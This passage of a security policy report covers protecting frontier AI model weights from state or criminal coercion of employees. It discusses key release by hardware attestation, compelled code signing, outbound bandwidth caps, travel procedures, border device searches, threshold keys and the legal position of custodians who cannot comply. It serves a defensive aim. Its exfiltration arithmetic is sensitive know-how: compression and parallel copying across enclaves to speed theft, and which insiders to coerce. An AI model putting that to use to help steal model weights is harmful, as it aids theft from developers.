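The chip then decrypts the weights inside memory that the host computer cannot read. Large models run on many chips at once, so the draft SL5 standard also requires accelerators to authenticate each other and encrypt the data that passes between them. The engineer who starts the job never handles a key, and administrator rights on the host should not help her get one, so she has nothing to disclose or surrender that would decrypt the weights.

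### Who becomes worth compelling instead

Attestation proves that a chip is running approved code, but not that the code is harmless or that its approvers acted freely. A coercer will therefore target the approvers.

| Whom to compel | What the coercer would demand | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| People who sign code | A signature on a version that copies out the weights | Several signers in different countries |
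| People who set the release policy | An extra entry on the list of approved code | Several approvals and a waiting period for each change |
| People who run the key service | The service's own keys, or a version that skips the checks | Keeping its keys in an HSM with a quorum |
| The chip maker | A hidden weakness in official firmware, or a certificate for a fake chip | The AI company's own record of the chips it bought |

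The release policy partly determines how many of these people a coercer needs. If the key service accepts any code with the company's signature, the signers alone can release the weights. If the service accepts only signed code whose exact fingerprint is on a list, the coercer also needs the people who edit the list. With two signers and two different list editors, the coercer needs at least four people on this route instead of two. A company that uses such a list has to change it at every software update.

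The chip maker is harder to guard against. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if someone has full control of the host. This stops a compelled administrator from weakening the chip, but it also means that a government that can give the manufacturer orders may be able to obtain its customers' weights. An AI company can refuse firmware versions it has not approved, but it usually cannot inspect the source code, so it might unknowingly approve a malicious official update.

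### Apple's signature and the FBI

The best-known precedent for compelled signing is Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The phone imposed delays between passcode guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. Without these limits, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, at roughly 80 milliseconds per guess. But the phone would accept new system software only if Apple had signed it, so the FBI could not remove the limits itself.

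On 16 February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to supply signed software that would remove them on that one phone. Apple objected that it would have to create a separate version of its operating system, and relied partly on the First and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to Motherboard's *Here's Apple's Legal Response to the FBI*. The company estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Some Apple engineers told reporters that they might refuse to do it or resign. In March the government's lawyers, citing the Lavabit ruling, suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead of writing the software, if it preferred.

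Orenstein (2016), a magistrate judge in New York, refused to order Apple to bypass the passcode on another iPhone. He concluded that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order and that he would not have granted one even if it did. After the FBI found another way into the phone in the California case, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) released Apple from its obligation.

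An AI developer would be in a weaker position than Apple. The order against Apple covered a single phone and did not extend to other customers' data, whereas a single server with a complete set of weights gives a government the whole model. Apple could also argue that complying would take weeks of skilled work, but a program that copies weights out of memory may be quick to write. Keeping the signing key in an HSM does not help if the government asks for a signature.

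The developer can make a forced signature harder to hide by having its key service accept only code whose fingerprint appears in a log that nobody can secretly alter, with copies held by outside organizations. The malicious version would then leave a record, though someone would have to examine the code to recognize it as malicious.

### What accelerators could do in 2026

Attestation-based key release relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from a machine's operators while the machine is processing it. Commercial accelerators offered this only in part in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues compared them with the draft SL5 requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's main processor. The draft requirements call for the accelerator to enforce both itself, so that a compromised host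 cannot interfere. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

Manufacturers also don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. This matters little when the coercer has only an engineer in a foreign airport, who can't touch the machines, but the government of the country where the data centre stands can seize the hardware or compel a technician who works on it. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted inside an accelerator, possibly including automatic erasure. It also calls for buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

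### Weight enclaves and a cap on outbound data

The draft also limits how quickly anyone could remove the weights if these protections failed. All systems that work directly with the weights, such as those for training and running models, go into "weight enclaves". Each enclave is an isolated network inside a single facility, and hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave per second. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards also include outbound bandwidth limits.

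The cap works because weights are very large. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying it takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

A 10-gigabit connection without a cap could copy the whole model in about 27 minutes. Officers who controlled an engineer and all her software for 48 hours could copy 216 gigabytes over the capped link, or about 11% of the model. The cap gives the company time to notice a detention and revoke access, even if every approval and login looks valid.

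The margin can shrink, however. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, cuts the time needed to steal them from 18.5 days to 4.6. If five enclaves hold the same model and the coercer can take a different fifth from each, the time falls to about 22 hours. The company should set a single cap across all copies and assume that the coercer will compress the weights.

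Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. At about four bytes per token (a short piece of text), 10 megabits per second can carry some 300,000 tokens per second, which may be enough for internal research. A public service that sent out 100 million tokens per second would need 3.2 gigabits per second, and a coercer who could use all that capacity could copy the model in under an hour and a half. The draft suggests reducing the output, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The cap may also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

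A network cap does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and 2 terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. It also does not restrain anyone who can replace the limiting hardware, including a government that seizes the building. It does not protect small secrets either, because a 32-byte decryption key passes through a 10-megabit link in about 26 microseconds. A state that already has an encrypted backup therefore needs almost no bandwidth to make it readable.

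People can also take information out without using the network. RAND observed in 2024 that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. In a later study of algorithmic insights, it added that know-how can leak through conversations and visible screens. An interrogator can obtain it in the same way.

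## Travelling without access

The officers in the border case had good reason to detain the engineer, because she had her laptop, her security key and the right to log in, and her colleagues at home would help if something stopped working. Her company can remove all of this before she leaves. Officers can then still question her about what she remembers, but she has nothing to hand over and can do nothing to bring them closer to the weights.

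### From booking to return

A travel procedure of this kind has five steps:

1. The engineer tells the security team where she is going and when. The team reviews what she could do from abroad and whether other custodians will be in the same country, since each visitor adds to the number its government can reach.
2. She leaves her own laptop, phone and security key at the office and takes loaned devices that contain no company files, saved passwords or keys.
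3. Before she sets off, the company suspends her roles and her key share.
4. While she is abroad, colleagues refuse every request to restore her access, whoever asks and whatever the reason.
5. When she returns, the security team inspects and wipes the loaned devices, and restores her access in person.

The review produces a calendar of custodians' trips, which would show a coercer where and when to find each of them. Only the few people who run the procedure should be able to see it.

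Suspending an engineer's roles prevents her from requesting access, approving a colleague's request, signing code or declaring an emergency. The company also has to close her open sessions and stop any AI agents that run under her credentials, because an agent that takes instructions from her phone is equivalent to a remote login.

The company can suspend a travelling engineer's key share by refreshing the other holders' shares without her, as it would for a departing employee. When she returns, the other holders jointly compute a new share for her. More simply, she can leave her share in an office safe that only two other people together can open.

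If officers take a laptop out of an engineer's sight, they may add something to it, so her loaned devices should not connect to the company's internal network after she returns. The company has to inspect the devices before wiping them, because wiping would destroy any evidence of tampering. After a trip to a dangerous destination, destroying a laptop may be cheaper than establishing that it is clean.

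Nobody should wipe a device during a search. Digital Journal's *US man accused of destroying evidence by wiping phone at airport* (2026) describes an American activist who was stopped in Atlanta in January 2025. *Password, Please* (Caffier, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted him for using a duress PIN while officers were questioning him. A traveller might face a similar accusation if the company remotely wiped her laptop while officers had it. Closing the traveller's accounts is more effective and leaves the device unchanged.

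### Why an empty laptop is not enough

The loaned laptop does less to protect the weights than any other part of this procedure, though it is the most visible. From the second of five security levels, RAND's benchmarks require companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops, so officers who seize a laptop are unlikely to find a model on it. Carrying an empty laptop mainly protects emails, documents and saved passwords.

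If the engineer's account still works, officers can hand back her empty laptop and make her log in, which gives them everything she can reach from her desk. Leaving her security key at home helps only if the helpdesk won't register a new one for a traveller who says she has lost hers. A company that can take only one of the five steps should suspend the account.

Suspending an engineer's access while she travels fails if a phone call can restore it. Officers can make her ring a colleague and say that a training run will crash unless she gets in tonight. A colleague who can restore access may believe her, or may suspect that she is being coerced and give in to protect her. If the system restores access only when she appears in person at her home office, the colleague has no decision to make, and the officers gain nothing by pressuring either of them.

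The rule has to cover executives too, as well as indirect access, such as asking a colleague to run a command or send a file. During an outage, colleagues can still phone a travelling engineer for advice, but they should do the work themselves and check her suggestions as carefully as they would a stranger's.

The engineer should also carry a letter explaining that she has no access and that nobody can restore it while she is away. Officers may not believe it, and how the law treats someone who cannot comply is a separate question. But anyone who knows in advance that her access can't be restored during the trip has less reason to try to coerce her.

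Travelling without access doesn't help if officers release the engineer with instructions to copy the weights when she returns to work, and threaten her parents to make her comply. The controls at her workplace, above all the second approver, have to protect against that.

### Device searches at the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made 47,517 basic and 4,564 advanced device searches between October 2025 and June 2026, the first three quarters of its fiscal year. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* reports a 32% increase over the previous year, using data that CBC News obtained from the agency. The nine-month total of about 52,000 nearly matches the roughly 55,000 that Caffier gives for all of fiscal 2025.

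A device search is still unlikely for an ordinary traveller. CBP processed more than 419 million travellers in fiscal 2025 and sent about 3% of them to secondary inspection, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*. There was about one device search for every 7,600 travellers. A company whose staff enter the country 8,000 times a year should therefore expect about one search a year, even if no official is interested in the company.

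These averages are a poor guide to a custodian's risk, because officers choose most of the people they search. The risk also varies with citizenship. CP24's *Electronic device searches by US border officials are on the rise* (2025) reports that about 78% of the people searched in fiscal 2024 were not US citizens. Many AI researchers are not US citizens either.

CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive in force since 1 January, sets out what officers may demand from people entering or leaving the country. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device and needs no suspicion. An advanced search, in which an officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of an offence or a national security concern. An engineer who works on frontier models could plausibly fall under the national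 security ground without having done anything wrong.

At the US border, travellers must present their devices in a condition that allows inspection, and officers may ask for passcodes. If officers cannot get into a device, they may keep it, ordinarily for up to five days, though managers can extend this repeatedly. US citizens who refuse will still be admitted but may lose the device, whereas non-citizens risk being turned away, according to PetaPixel's *Electronic Device and Smartphone Searches at US Border Hit Record High* (2025).

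Under the directive, officers may examine only what is on the device, including emails that an app has saved there. They must disconnect it from networks or have the traveller do so, and may not use her passcodes to reach data stored only elsewhere. Against an officer who follows these rules, an empty laptop gives good protection even if the traveller's account still works. But the directive is an internal policy that gives travellers no enforceable rights, and it does not bind any other country.

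CBP also says that searches can uncover export-controlled information and stolen trade secrets. Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they may pass copies to other agencies, including foreign police, where law and policy allow. An engineer could therefore lose control of training code on her laptop in a search that began for an unrelated reason.

On 17 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled that border officers need neither a warrant nor suspicion to search a traveller's phone (Buia, 2026, *Canadians could face more phone searches at U.S. border after court ruling*). The ruling removed protections that lower courts had begun to build in 2023, according to Laperruque (2026) in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*. One judge agreed with the outcome but disagreed that such searches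 are routine and need no suspicion, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*.

Other countries' laws give officials similar powers. New Zealand's customs officers have been able to demand passwords since 2018 if they have reasonable cause to suspect certain offences. In China, rules in force since July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices.

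### Shatter Secrets

An engineer who needs her files at the destination might want a laptop that nobody can unlock at the border but that she can unlock afterwards. *Shatter Secrets* (Atwater and Goldberg, 2018) proposes a way to do this with secret sharing. The traveller gives shares of her laptop's encryption key to friends who live where she is going, then erases the key. She carries a second device, such as a phone, to manage the process.

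| Step | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| She splits the laptop's key into shares on the phone | The laptop could not easily run the recovery software while its own disk was locked |
| She encrypts each share under another key, *K*, which stays on the phone | Friends who pool their shares cannot recover the laptop's key without her |
| She sends one encrypted share to each friend over a secure channel | Anyone who recorded the messages should not be able to decrypt them later |
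| She erases the laptop's key and all the shares from both devices, but keeps *K* | At the border she cannot unlock the laptop, whatever anyone threatens |
| After crossing, she visits enough friends and taps her phone against theirs | Nobody can obtain the shares by phoning the friends and pretending to be her |
| Her phone decrypts the collected shares and rebuilds the laptop's key | She can now unlock the laptop |

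The taps use near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over a few centimetres. Atwater and Goldberg chose NFC because it makes sending a share over a distance cumbersome. They did not want to rely on a confirmation message on the friends' phones, because people who see many such messages tend to agree without checking.

Meeting in person also defends against a delayed attack. Officers might secretly copy the locked laptop and *K*, let the traveller go, and wait for her friends to send the shares over a network the officers can monitor, then use them to unlock the copy. If the shares pass only between two phones in the same room, the officers have to get hold of the friends' phones as well.

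Atwater and Goldberg considered simpler tricks, such as posting the password to oneself or downloading the data after arrival. They objected that these depend on lying to officers, on messages that someone else could fake, or on actions that officers can force the traveller to perform. Their own scheme can also protect the password of an online account, but only if the traveller cannot reset it by email, because officers could make her do so.

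They define the threshold *t* as the largest number of shares that reveals nothing, so recovery takes *t* + 1 shares. If any three of five friends are enough, their *t* is 2, while most descriptions of Shamir's scheme would give 3.

*Shatter Secrets* is a position paper with a working Android app, but it reports no user study or security evaluation. Nobody has shown that ordinary travellers can follow the steps without locking themselves out, that friends will be available when needed, or that officers will believe the traveller. The last point matters most. Atwater and Goldberg wanted the software, or perhaps press coverage, to make it obvious that no threat could unlock the device. But officers cannot confirm that the traveller kept no copy of the key, and few will have heard of the app. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, adopted the project in September 2018 and planned user research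 with journalists and activists in Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, followed by an evaluation. According to Open Privacy's *Shatter Secrets* web page, the work had no funding as of 2019.

### When the key holders are colleagues

An AI developer with an office at the destination could adapt the scheme by giving the shares to colleagues there. If five colleagues hold shares and three shares are enough, officers who have taken *K* from the engineer's phone need three more people, all within their jurisdiction and probably in one building. Atwater and Goldberg hoped that the friends would invoke their rights as citizens against search and seizure. That hope is reasonable where courts restrain the police, but those rights offer little protection where the state compelling the engineer can detain the friends too.

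Colleagues are also easier to find than friends, because a staff directory or a professional networking site may list them.

The state may not need to compel the colleagues who hold the shares. Officers can release the engineer, tell her to collect the shares and threaten her family if she warns anyone. When she visits her three colleagues, they can confirm who she is but not that she is acting freely, so the state has to compel only one person instead of four. The scheme assumes that the danger ends once the traveller has left the checkpoint, which is fair for a routine search but not for a state that wants a particular company's model.

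Moving the shares to colleagues elsewhere doesn't fix the design. If too few holders live at the destination to unlock the laptop, neither the state nor the engineer can collect enough shares there. She can recover her key only after leaving, so she is no better off than if she had travelled without it. A company might still use the scheme for a researcher's unpublished slides on a trip to a country it trusts. For anything that leads to the weights, however, the procedure should prevent the traveller from regaining access at the destination.

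### Travel rules in security standards

Official advice on loaned devices mostly covers how to secure the device itself. SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that also contains the two-person rule, has a control for travel to places of significant risk. The organization issues specially configured equipment, for instance with a clean disk and few applications, then checks it for tampering and reinstalls its software on return. Many American universities lend staff clean laptops for certain destinations, and their advice often suggests leaving files at home and reaching them over a secure connection. This is sensible protection against theft, but a compelled traveller can still log in.

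Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further in their levels for protecting know-how. At level 4, staff need approval before international travel, especially to high-risk destinations. They may connect to sensitive systems only from a few approved, fixed office locations, not from a hotel or a shared desk, even if the connection would work. The security team also checks combined records, including trips to high-risk places, for unusual patterns.

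At level 5, remote work on protected know-how stops completely. A trip to a high-risk country or event requires a security review and a senior manager's approval, and the company may forbid it for some roles.

The location rule at level 4 is the closest of these to suspending access, but it works only if the employee is free to obey it. An engineer under threat will break it, so the company's systems have to refuse the connection.

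The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is milder on paper. At the fourth of the five personnel tiers, its access agreements add a duty to notify the company of travel, but the draft leaves the details to a separate framework document. Notification alone prevents nothing, but the draft already rules out logins from outside the hardened areas, so the company would use the notice mainly to know when to suspend a key share and when to worry that someone has not come back.

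The two documents differ partly because they are meant to protect different things. Once a company has suspended an engineer's access, her trip poses little danger to the weights, but it still exposes whatever she remembers, and only restricting the trip protects that. A company that applies level 5 travel rules to every custodian of the weights would therefore impose restrictions that many of them do not need.

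### What the rules cost researchers

A researcher whose access is suspended loses some working time on every trip, and the disruption to the company can be greater when several custodians travel together. If three of the five holders of a 3-of-5 key go to the same conference, the two at home cannot restore a backup until someone returns. The company has to stagger trips or accept the wait. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want people in highly privileged roles to take mandatory holidays and rotate their duties, so that a substitute might notice misuse. A company that does this is already used to working without any one person, so suspending a traveller's access disrupts it less.

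Restrictions on the trip itself are more divisive. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply over measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. Neither side denied the security need or the harm, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the harm. Only one of the 20 workshop participants is listed under AI research, so researchers had little voice in that debate.

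Travel restrictions fall most heavily on researchers whose families live in countries that the company considers high-risk. Missing a conference is a professional setback, but a researcher who is barred from visiting a sick parent may resign. Level 4 also requires staff with access to the most sensitive know-how to disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion, so she has to disclose her relationship with her parents as well as ask permission to visit them. If she works in the United States on a visa, border officers could also deny her entry on her return if she refuses a search.

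A ban can make the company less safe. An employee who expects a refusal may describe a family visit as a holiday somewhere else, then travel with her roles and key share still active and without the company knowing where she is. A company that wants honest notice has to make it easy to give. It can suspend access automatically for every trip abroad, whatever the traveller's nationality or destination, and ask no one to justify seeing relatives. It can also waive the notice period for a funeral, because suspending an account takes only minutes.

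For the few people whose knowledge is too valuable to expose, the company could pay for relatives to visit them or meet them in a third country. This won't work if, for example, a parent is too ill to fly or cannot get a visa. The company then has to either accept the risk or move the researcher to less sensitive work well before the trip, which helps only to the extent that her knowledge goes out of date.

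## What happens to a person who cannot comply

Split keys, second approvers, hardware-bound credentials and suspended access all make a custodian unable to give a coercer what he wants, even if she is willing. This protects the weights, but whether it also protects her depends on how courts treat people who say they cannot comply and, where no court is involved, on whether her captors believe her.

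### Inability before an American court

An American judge can hold someone in contempt for disobeying an order, and fine or jail her until she complies. Being unable to comply is a defence, but she has to raise it and support it with evidence.

At least one litigant has used Shamir's scheme to argue that he could not comply. In *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the estate of David Kleiman sued his former associate, the computer scientist Craig Wright, over early bitcoin. The plaintiffs wanted a list of the bitcoin that Wright had held at the end of 2013. Wright testified that the information was in an encrypted file that took eight key shares to open, and that he had only seven. A courier was supposed to bring the missing share in January 2020.

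The magistrate judge, Bruce Reinhart, rejected this account, which rested on Wright's word alone. The district judge, Beth Bloom, agreed and made two further points that matter to honest custodians. A person who claims inability must also show that she made "in good faith all reasonable efforts to comply", and Wright admitted that he had not looked at the file. He had also resisted the request for about ten months before arguing that compliance was impossible, and Bloom thought this deserved a penalty even if his story was true. She ordered him to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the dispute but cancelled harsher sanctions that would have treated contested facts as proven.

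A custodian at an AI company should have much better evidence that she cannot comply. She can point to a written policy that predates the demand, system logs, and colleagues who can testify about how the key works. But she has to say at the first opportunity that she cannot comply.

Courts are more suspicious of people who arranged their own inability to comply. The closest precedents involve offshore trusts. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of fraud had put money into a Cook Islands trust, whose terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money back. A federal appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against them because they had kept other powers over the trust. It left open whether an inability they had planned would have excused them if it had been real. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), another appeals court held that inability of one's own making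 is no defence. The debtor spent more than six years in jail, until a judge concluded that keeping him there would never make him pay.

A company that splits a key before any dispute arises, to guard against thieves and foreign states, can explain why it cannot comply better than these debtors could. The custodian's position is even stronger because she did not design the system. But a system that locks her out whenever a court order arrives would look much like the Cook Islands trust, whereas suspending her access for every foreign trip is an ordinary precaution.

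Timing also matters in criminal law, because an engineer who gave up her key share a week before flying has destroyed nothing that officers were trying to seize. Samuel Tunick, the activist indicted over a duress PIN at Atlanta airport, is charged with destroying property to prevent its seizure. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) describes the prosecution as probably the first of its kind in the United States. According to Remillard's *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN* (2026), prosecutors allege that an officer typed in the PIN Tunick had supplied and that the phone went blank and restarted. The Straits Times' *US man facing charges after allegedly providing a passcode* (2026) reports that his lawyers argue that the search was illegal and that officers denied him a lawyer. The case was still open in September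 2026.

### Inability and a British disclosure notice

British law is easier on someone who cannot comply. Section 53 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* makes it an offence to knowingly fail to make the disclosure a notice requires. If prosecutors show that the engineer once had the key, the court presumes that she still has it. She can defeat the presumption with enough evidence to raise a real doubt, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she still had it. The maximum sentence is five years in national security cases and two in most others.

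But the Act still places duties on an engineer who cannot decrypt the material. Under section 50, if she lacks a key needed to decrypt it, she must hand over any key she does have. A single key share counts, because section 56 defines a key to include data that works only together with other keys. If she no longer has her key, the authorities can require her to disclose whatever she knows that would help them find it or make the material readable. An engineer whose share the company suspended before her trip might therefore have to say who holds the other shares.

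Under the Home Office's code of practice for these powers, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), the authorities may serve separate notices on enough holders of a split key to decrypt the material together, or one notice on a holder who "undertakes to seek the assistance" of the others. That wording suggests that the holder can decline this role, but someone facing a prison sentence may not feel free to do so.

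The Act's broad definition of possession may also help an engineer who is the only holder of her share. A company possesses a key if a person under its control has it, so the company counts as a second possessor. She may then benefit from the rule that notices normally go to senior officers, though a narrower reading of the definition would leave her without that protection.

### The foregone-conclusion doctrine

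The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from compelling people to give testimony that incriminates them. An act can count as testimony if it reveals what a person knows. Unlocking a phone, for instance, shows that the person knows the passcode. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government may still compel such an act if what it reveals is a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the government already knows it and does not have to rely on the person's honesty.

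Courts disagree about how the privilege against self-incrimination applies to passwords. *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (Kerr, 2019) proposes that a refusal should stand unless the government can show independently that the suspect knows the password. One federal court required "clear and convincing evidence" that the suspect could decrypt his devices, and found that the government had met that standard (Techdirt, *Another Federal Court Says Compelled Decryption Doesn't Raise Fifth Amendment Issues*).

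The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed judges to compel suspects to enter or disclose passwords, while those of Indiana and Pennsylvania have ruled for suspects. Illinois's highest court also allowed compulsion in 2023 (Techdirt, *Top Court In Illinois Says Compelling Password Production Isn't A Fifth Amendment Violation*, 2023), and Utah's ruled for the suspect that December (Brome, *Supreme Court Restricts Geofence Warrants*, 2026). Courts are also divided over compelling suspects to unlock devices with a face or fingerprint, and the Supreme Court had not settled the matter when Ormsbee wrote *Opening Pandora's Phone* (2025).

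European law has moved towards compulsion. In *Minteh v. France*, decided in May 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that forcing a suspect to reveal a phone password does not violate the right against self-incrimination. Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026) finds the reasoning unconvincing.

A rule that makes the government prove that a person can comply would help a custodian, since the company's records show that she cannot decrypt anything alone. But the Fifth Amendment protects her less than it protects a suspect, because it covers only what might incriminate her, and an engineer who has done nothing wrong often has nothing incriminating to reveal. Prosecutors can also remove the protection by granting her immunity.

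An engineer's legal protection also depends on whether a secret is hers or the company's. In a 2015 case, former employees of the bank Capital One refused to give the Securities and Exchange Commission the passcodes to their phones, which the bank did not know. The court sided with the employees (Techdirt's *Court Says Fifth Amendment Covers Smartphone Passcodes* (2015)). A PIN that an engineer has memorized may get similar protection, but a key share on a company smart card may not, because employees generally cannot use the Fifth Amendment to withhold company records.

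### What a court can check

Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022), in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?*, formalize the doctrine mathematically. They distinguish two things a person implicitly asserts by obeying an order, ability ("I can do it") and conformity ("I did do it"), and argue that courts have neglected conformity. In a Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt* (2014), the court ordered a suspect not to enter a fake password, though it had no way to check whether he obeyed. The court therefore relied on his honesty, which *Fisher* does not allow.

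Cohen and colleagues propose that the government announce a test, *V*, that it will run after the person acts. The person may do anything that passes the test. The government must also present its evidence, *E*, and describe an example action, *A\**. The test is "demonstrable" if, in every state of the world consistent with *E*, the person can perform *A\** and the result passes *V*.

A demonstrable test can still be useless to the government if, for example, it accepts any action. The test must therefore also "entail" the action the government wants, meaning that any response that passes lets the government efficiently work out what that action would have produced. If the government can prove that a suspect knows the password to an ordinary encrypted laptop, the test "the files are now readable" meets both conditions. But if the evidence leaves open the possibility that she does not know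 the password, no demonstrable test can entail decryption.

"Can the Government Compel Decryption?" does not discuss threshold keys, but its definitions extend to them. The paper calls a result demonstrable if the government can show in advance that the person is able to pass a test for it. Suppose an engineer holds one of three shares required to decrypt a backup. An order to make the backup readable would not meet this standard, because the other holders might refuse, and then nothing she did alone would pass the test. An order to produce her share would meet it if the government could prove that she has the share. Some schemes publish values that let custodians check their shares, and the government could use the same values to detect a fake.

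| Order | Can she obey it alone? | What could the court check? |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the backup | No | Whether the files are readable |
| Hand over her key share | Yes, unless the company has suspended it | Whether the share matches the published values |
| Request access to the weights | Yes, unless the company has suspended her roles | Whether the request is in the log |
| Ask the other holders to contribute | Yes, if she can contact them | Whether she asked, but not how hard she tried |
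| Name the other holders | Only if she knows who they are | Little, unless it can trace them independently |

The duty to make all reasonable efforts may well include requesting access and asking colleagues. A company should therefore tell its custodians to try sincerely to obey such orders, and rely on the other key holders to refuse. An engineer risks jail if the design depends on her stalling.

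Cohen and colleagues also prove that presenting more evidence never reduces what the government can compel. Publishing the design would therefore both help and hurt the engineer in court, since it shows what she cannot do and also what she can. Their framework is a proposal that judges need not follow. It deals only with self-incrimination, so it does not help a witness whom nobody suspects.

### The case for publishing the design

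A custodian's inability to comply will deter officers who are not answerable to a court only if they know about it and believe in it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The other side has to learn of this before it decides what to do. A secret two-person rule may protect the weights as well as a public one, but the officers would learn of it only after detaining the engineer.

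Publication should work better against criminals and opportunistic officials than against a state that badly wants one particular model. Suppose the weights are worth *V* to a coercer, detaining the engineer costs him *C*, and he believes the probability that she can deliver them is *q*. Detaining her is worthwhile for him if *qV* is greater than *C*. If *V* is $100 million and *C* is $10 million, a public rule that lowers *q* from 50% to 5% is enough to deter him. If *V* is $1 billion and *C* is $1 million, *q* would have to fall below 0.1%, and publication is unlikely to convince anyone to that degree.

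The company should publish the threshold, the rule that nobody can restore a traveller's access remotely, and the fact that executives are not exempt. It should not publish the names or locations of custodians. Confirmation by an outside auditor is worth more than the company's own statement, because a company would want to be believed whether or not the statement was true. Every traveller must also actually lack access, because if officers once find one who still has it, they will doubt the next one who says she has none.

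### The captive whom nobody believes

The strongest reason to doubt that inability protects people is that a captive who cannot comply can't end her ordeal by giving in, and has to wait until her captors believe she is unable to.

Suppose the people coercing an engineer start with a 10% suspicion that she is hiding a way in. They think anyone hiding one would have a 50% chance of giving in on each day of pressure, and they will release her once their suspicion falls below 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, their odds of 1 to 9 halve with each day that she reveals nothing, so they hold her for seven days. If a published design had lowered their initial suspicion to 1%, they would hold her for four. Publication would spare her three days in this example, but she would still spend four under pressure that she could have ended at once if she were able to comply.

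Real interrogators can be much harder to convince. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on CIA interrogations describes how the agency waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002 because it believed he was withholding information about planned attacks. He provided none. The interrogation team later judged the methods a success, partly because they had produced further evidence that he had not been withholding it.

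Captors may also believe that the engineer cannot comply and still hold her, because she can name the other key holders. Requiring several key holders then gives them a reason to question her for longer. A company can reduce this danger by having the system choose approvers and pass messages between key holders without revealing who they are. But in a small team people will guess who the others are, and captors may not believe a captive who truthfully says she doesn't know.

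Splitting access still has a good chance of reducing the total harm, because fewer coercers will think it worthwhile to detain anyone. All custodians share this benefit, but the harm falls on whoever is detained by mistake or out of disbelief that they cannot comply. There appears to be no data on which effect is larger.

### Why deniable encryption makes this worse

With deniable encryption, a device has at least two passwords. The real one opens the true contents, while a duress password opens harmless files without revealing that anything else is there. This may seem ideal for a traveller, who can appear to cooperate fully.

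The engineer can never show that she has finished cooperating. In the formal model of Cohen and colleagues, a deniable device does everything that an ordinary one does and has an extra hidden function, so everything the government observes about an ordinary device is also consistent with a deniable one. If officers know that her software offers a second password, they have a reason to keep asking for it after she has revealed her genuine password, even if she never set up a second one.

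Scholars disagree about how American law should treat duress passwords. Kerr thinks they will seldom raise a constitutional issue, because the government will not notice that someone has used one. Under the framework of Cohen and colleagues, a court may order a suspect to unlock a deniable device, but she may choose which password to enter. If the government knows of a particular file that only the real password reveals, it can rule out the duress password by making that file part of the test for compliance. So deniability may help a suspect in an American court in a way that it would not during an interrogation abroad.

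A company that wants people to believe its custodians cannot comply should not install deniable encryption on the devices they travel with, and should say publicly that it does not. A threshold key is better in this respect because the company can disclose how many shares exist and how many are needed to use the key. Anyone who accepts those numbers knows that a custodian who has surrendered her share does not have another to give.

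### Do these designs obstruct lawful investigations?

Governments can have legitimate reasons to want access to a developer's systems, such as investigating sabotage or a crime committed with a model. In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, Kerr argues that where the law is unclear, courts should not let encryption shift power too far away from the public interest in investigating crime. The same concern applies to a design explicitly meant to leave employees unable to obey. Fraudsters could use it too, and a company that deliberately puts keys out of reach of its own courts is in effect choosing which laws can bind it.

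The usual reply is that the state can serve an order openly on the company, which has lawyers, can challenge the order, and can call its custodians together if it loses. The design then only stops the state from quietly compelling one frightened employee, which a government acting lawfully should seldom need to do. British practice already tends to favour the open approach. Under the Home Office code, most notices go to senior officers, and investigators should consider businesses' need to keep their security intact and ask for readable information rather than keys wherever practical.

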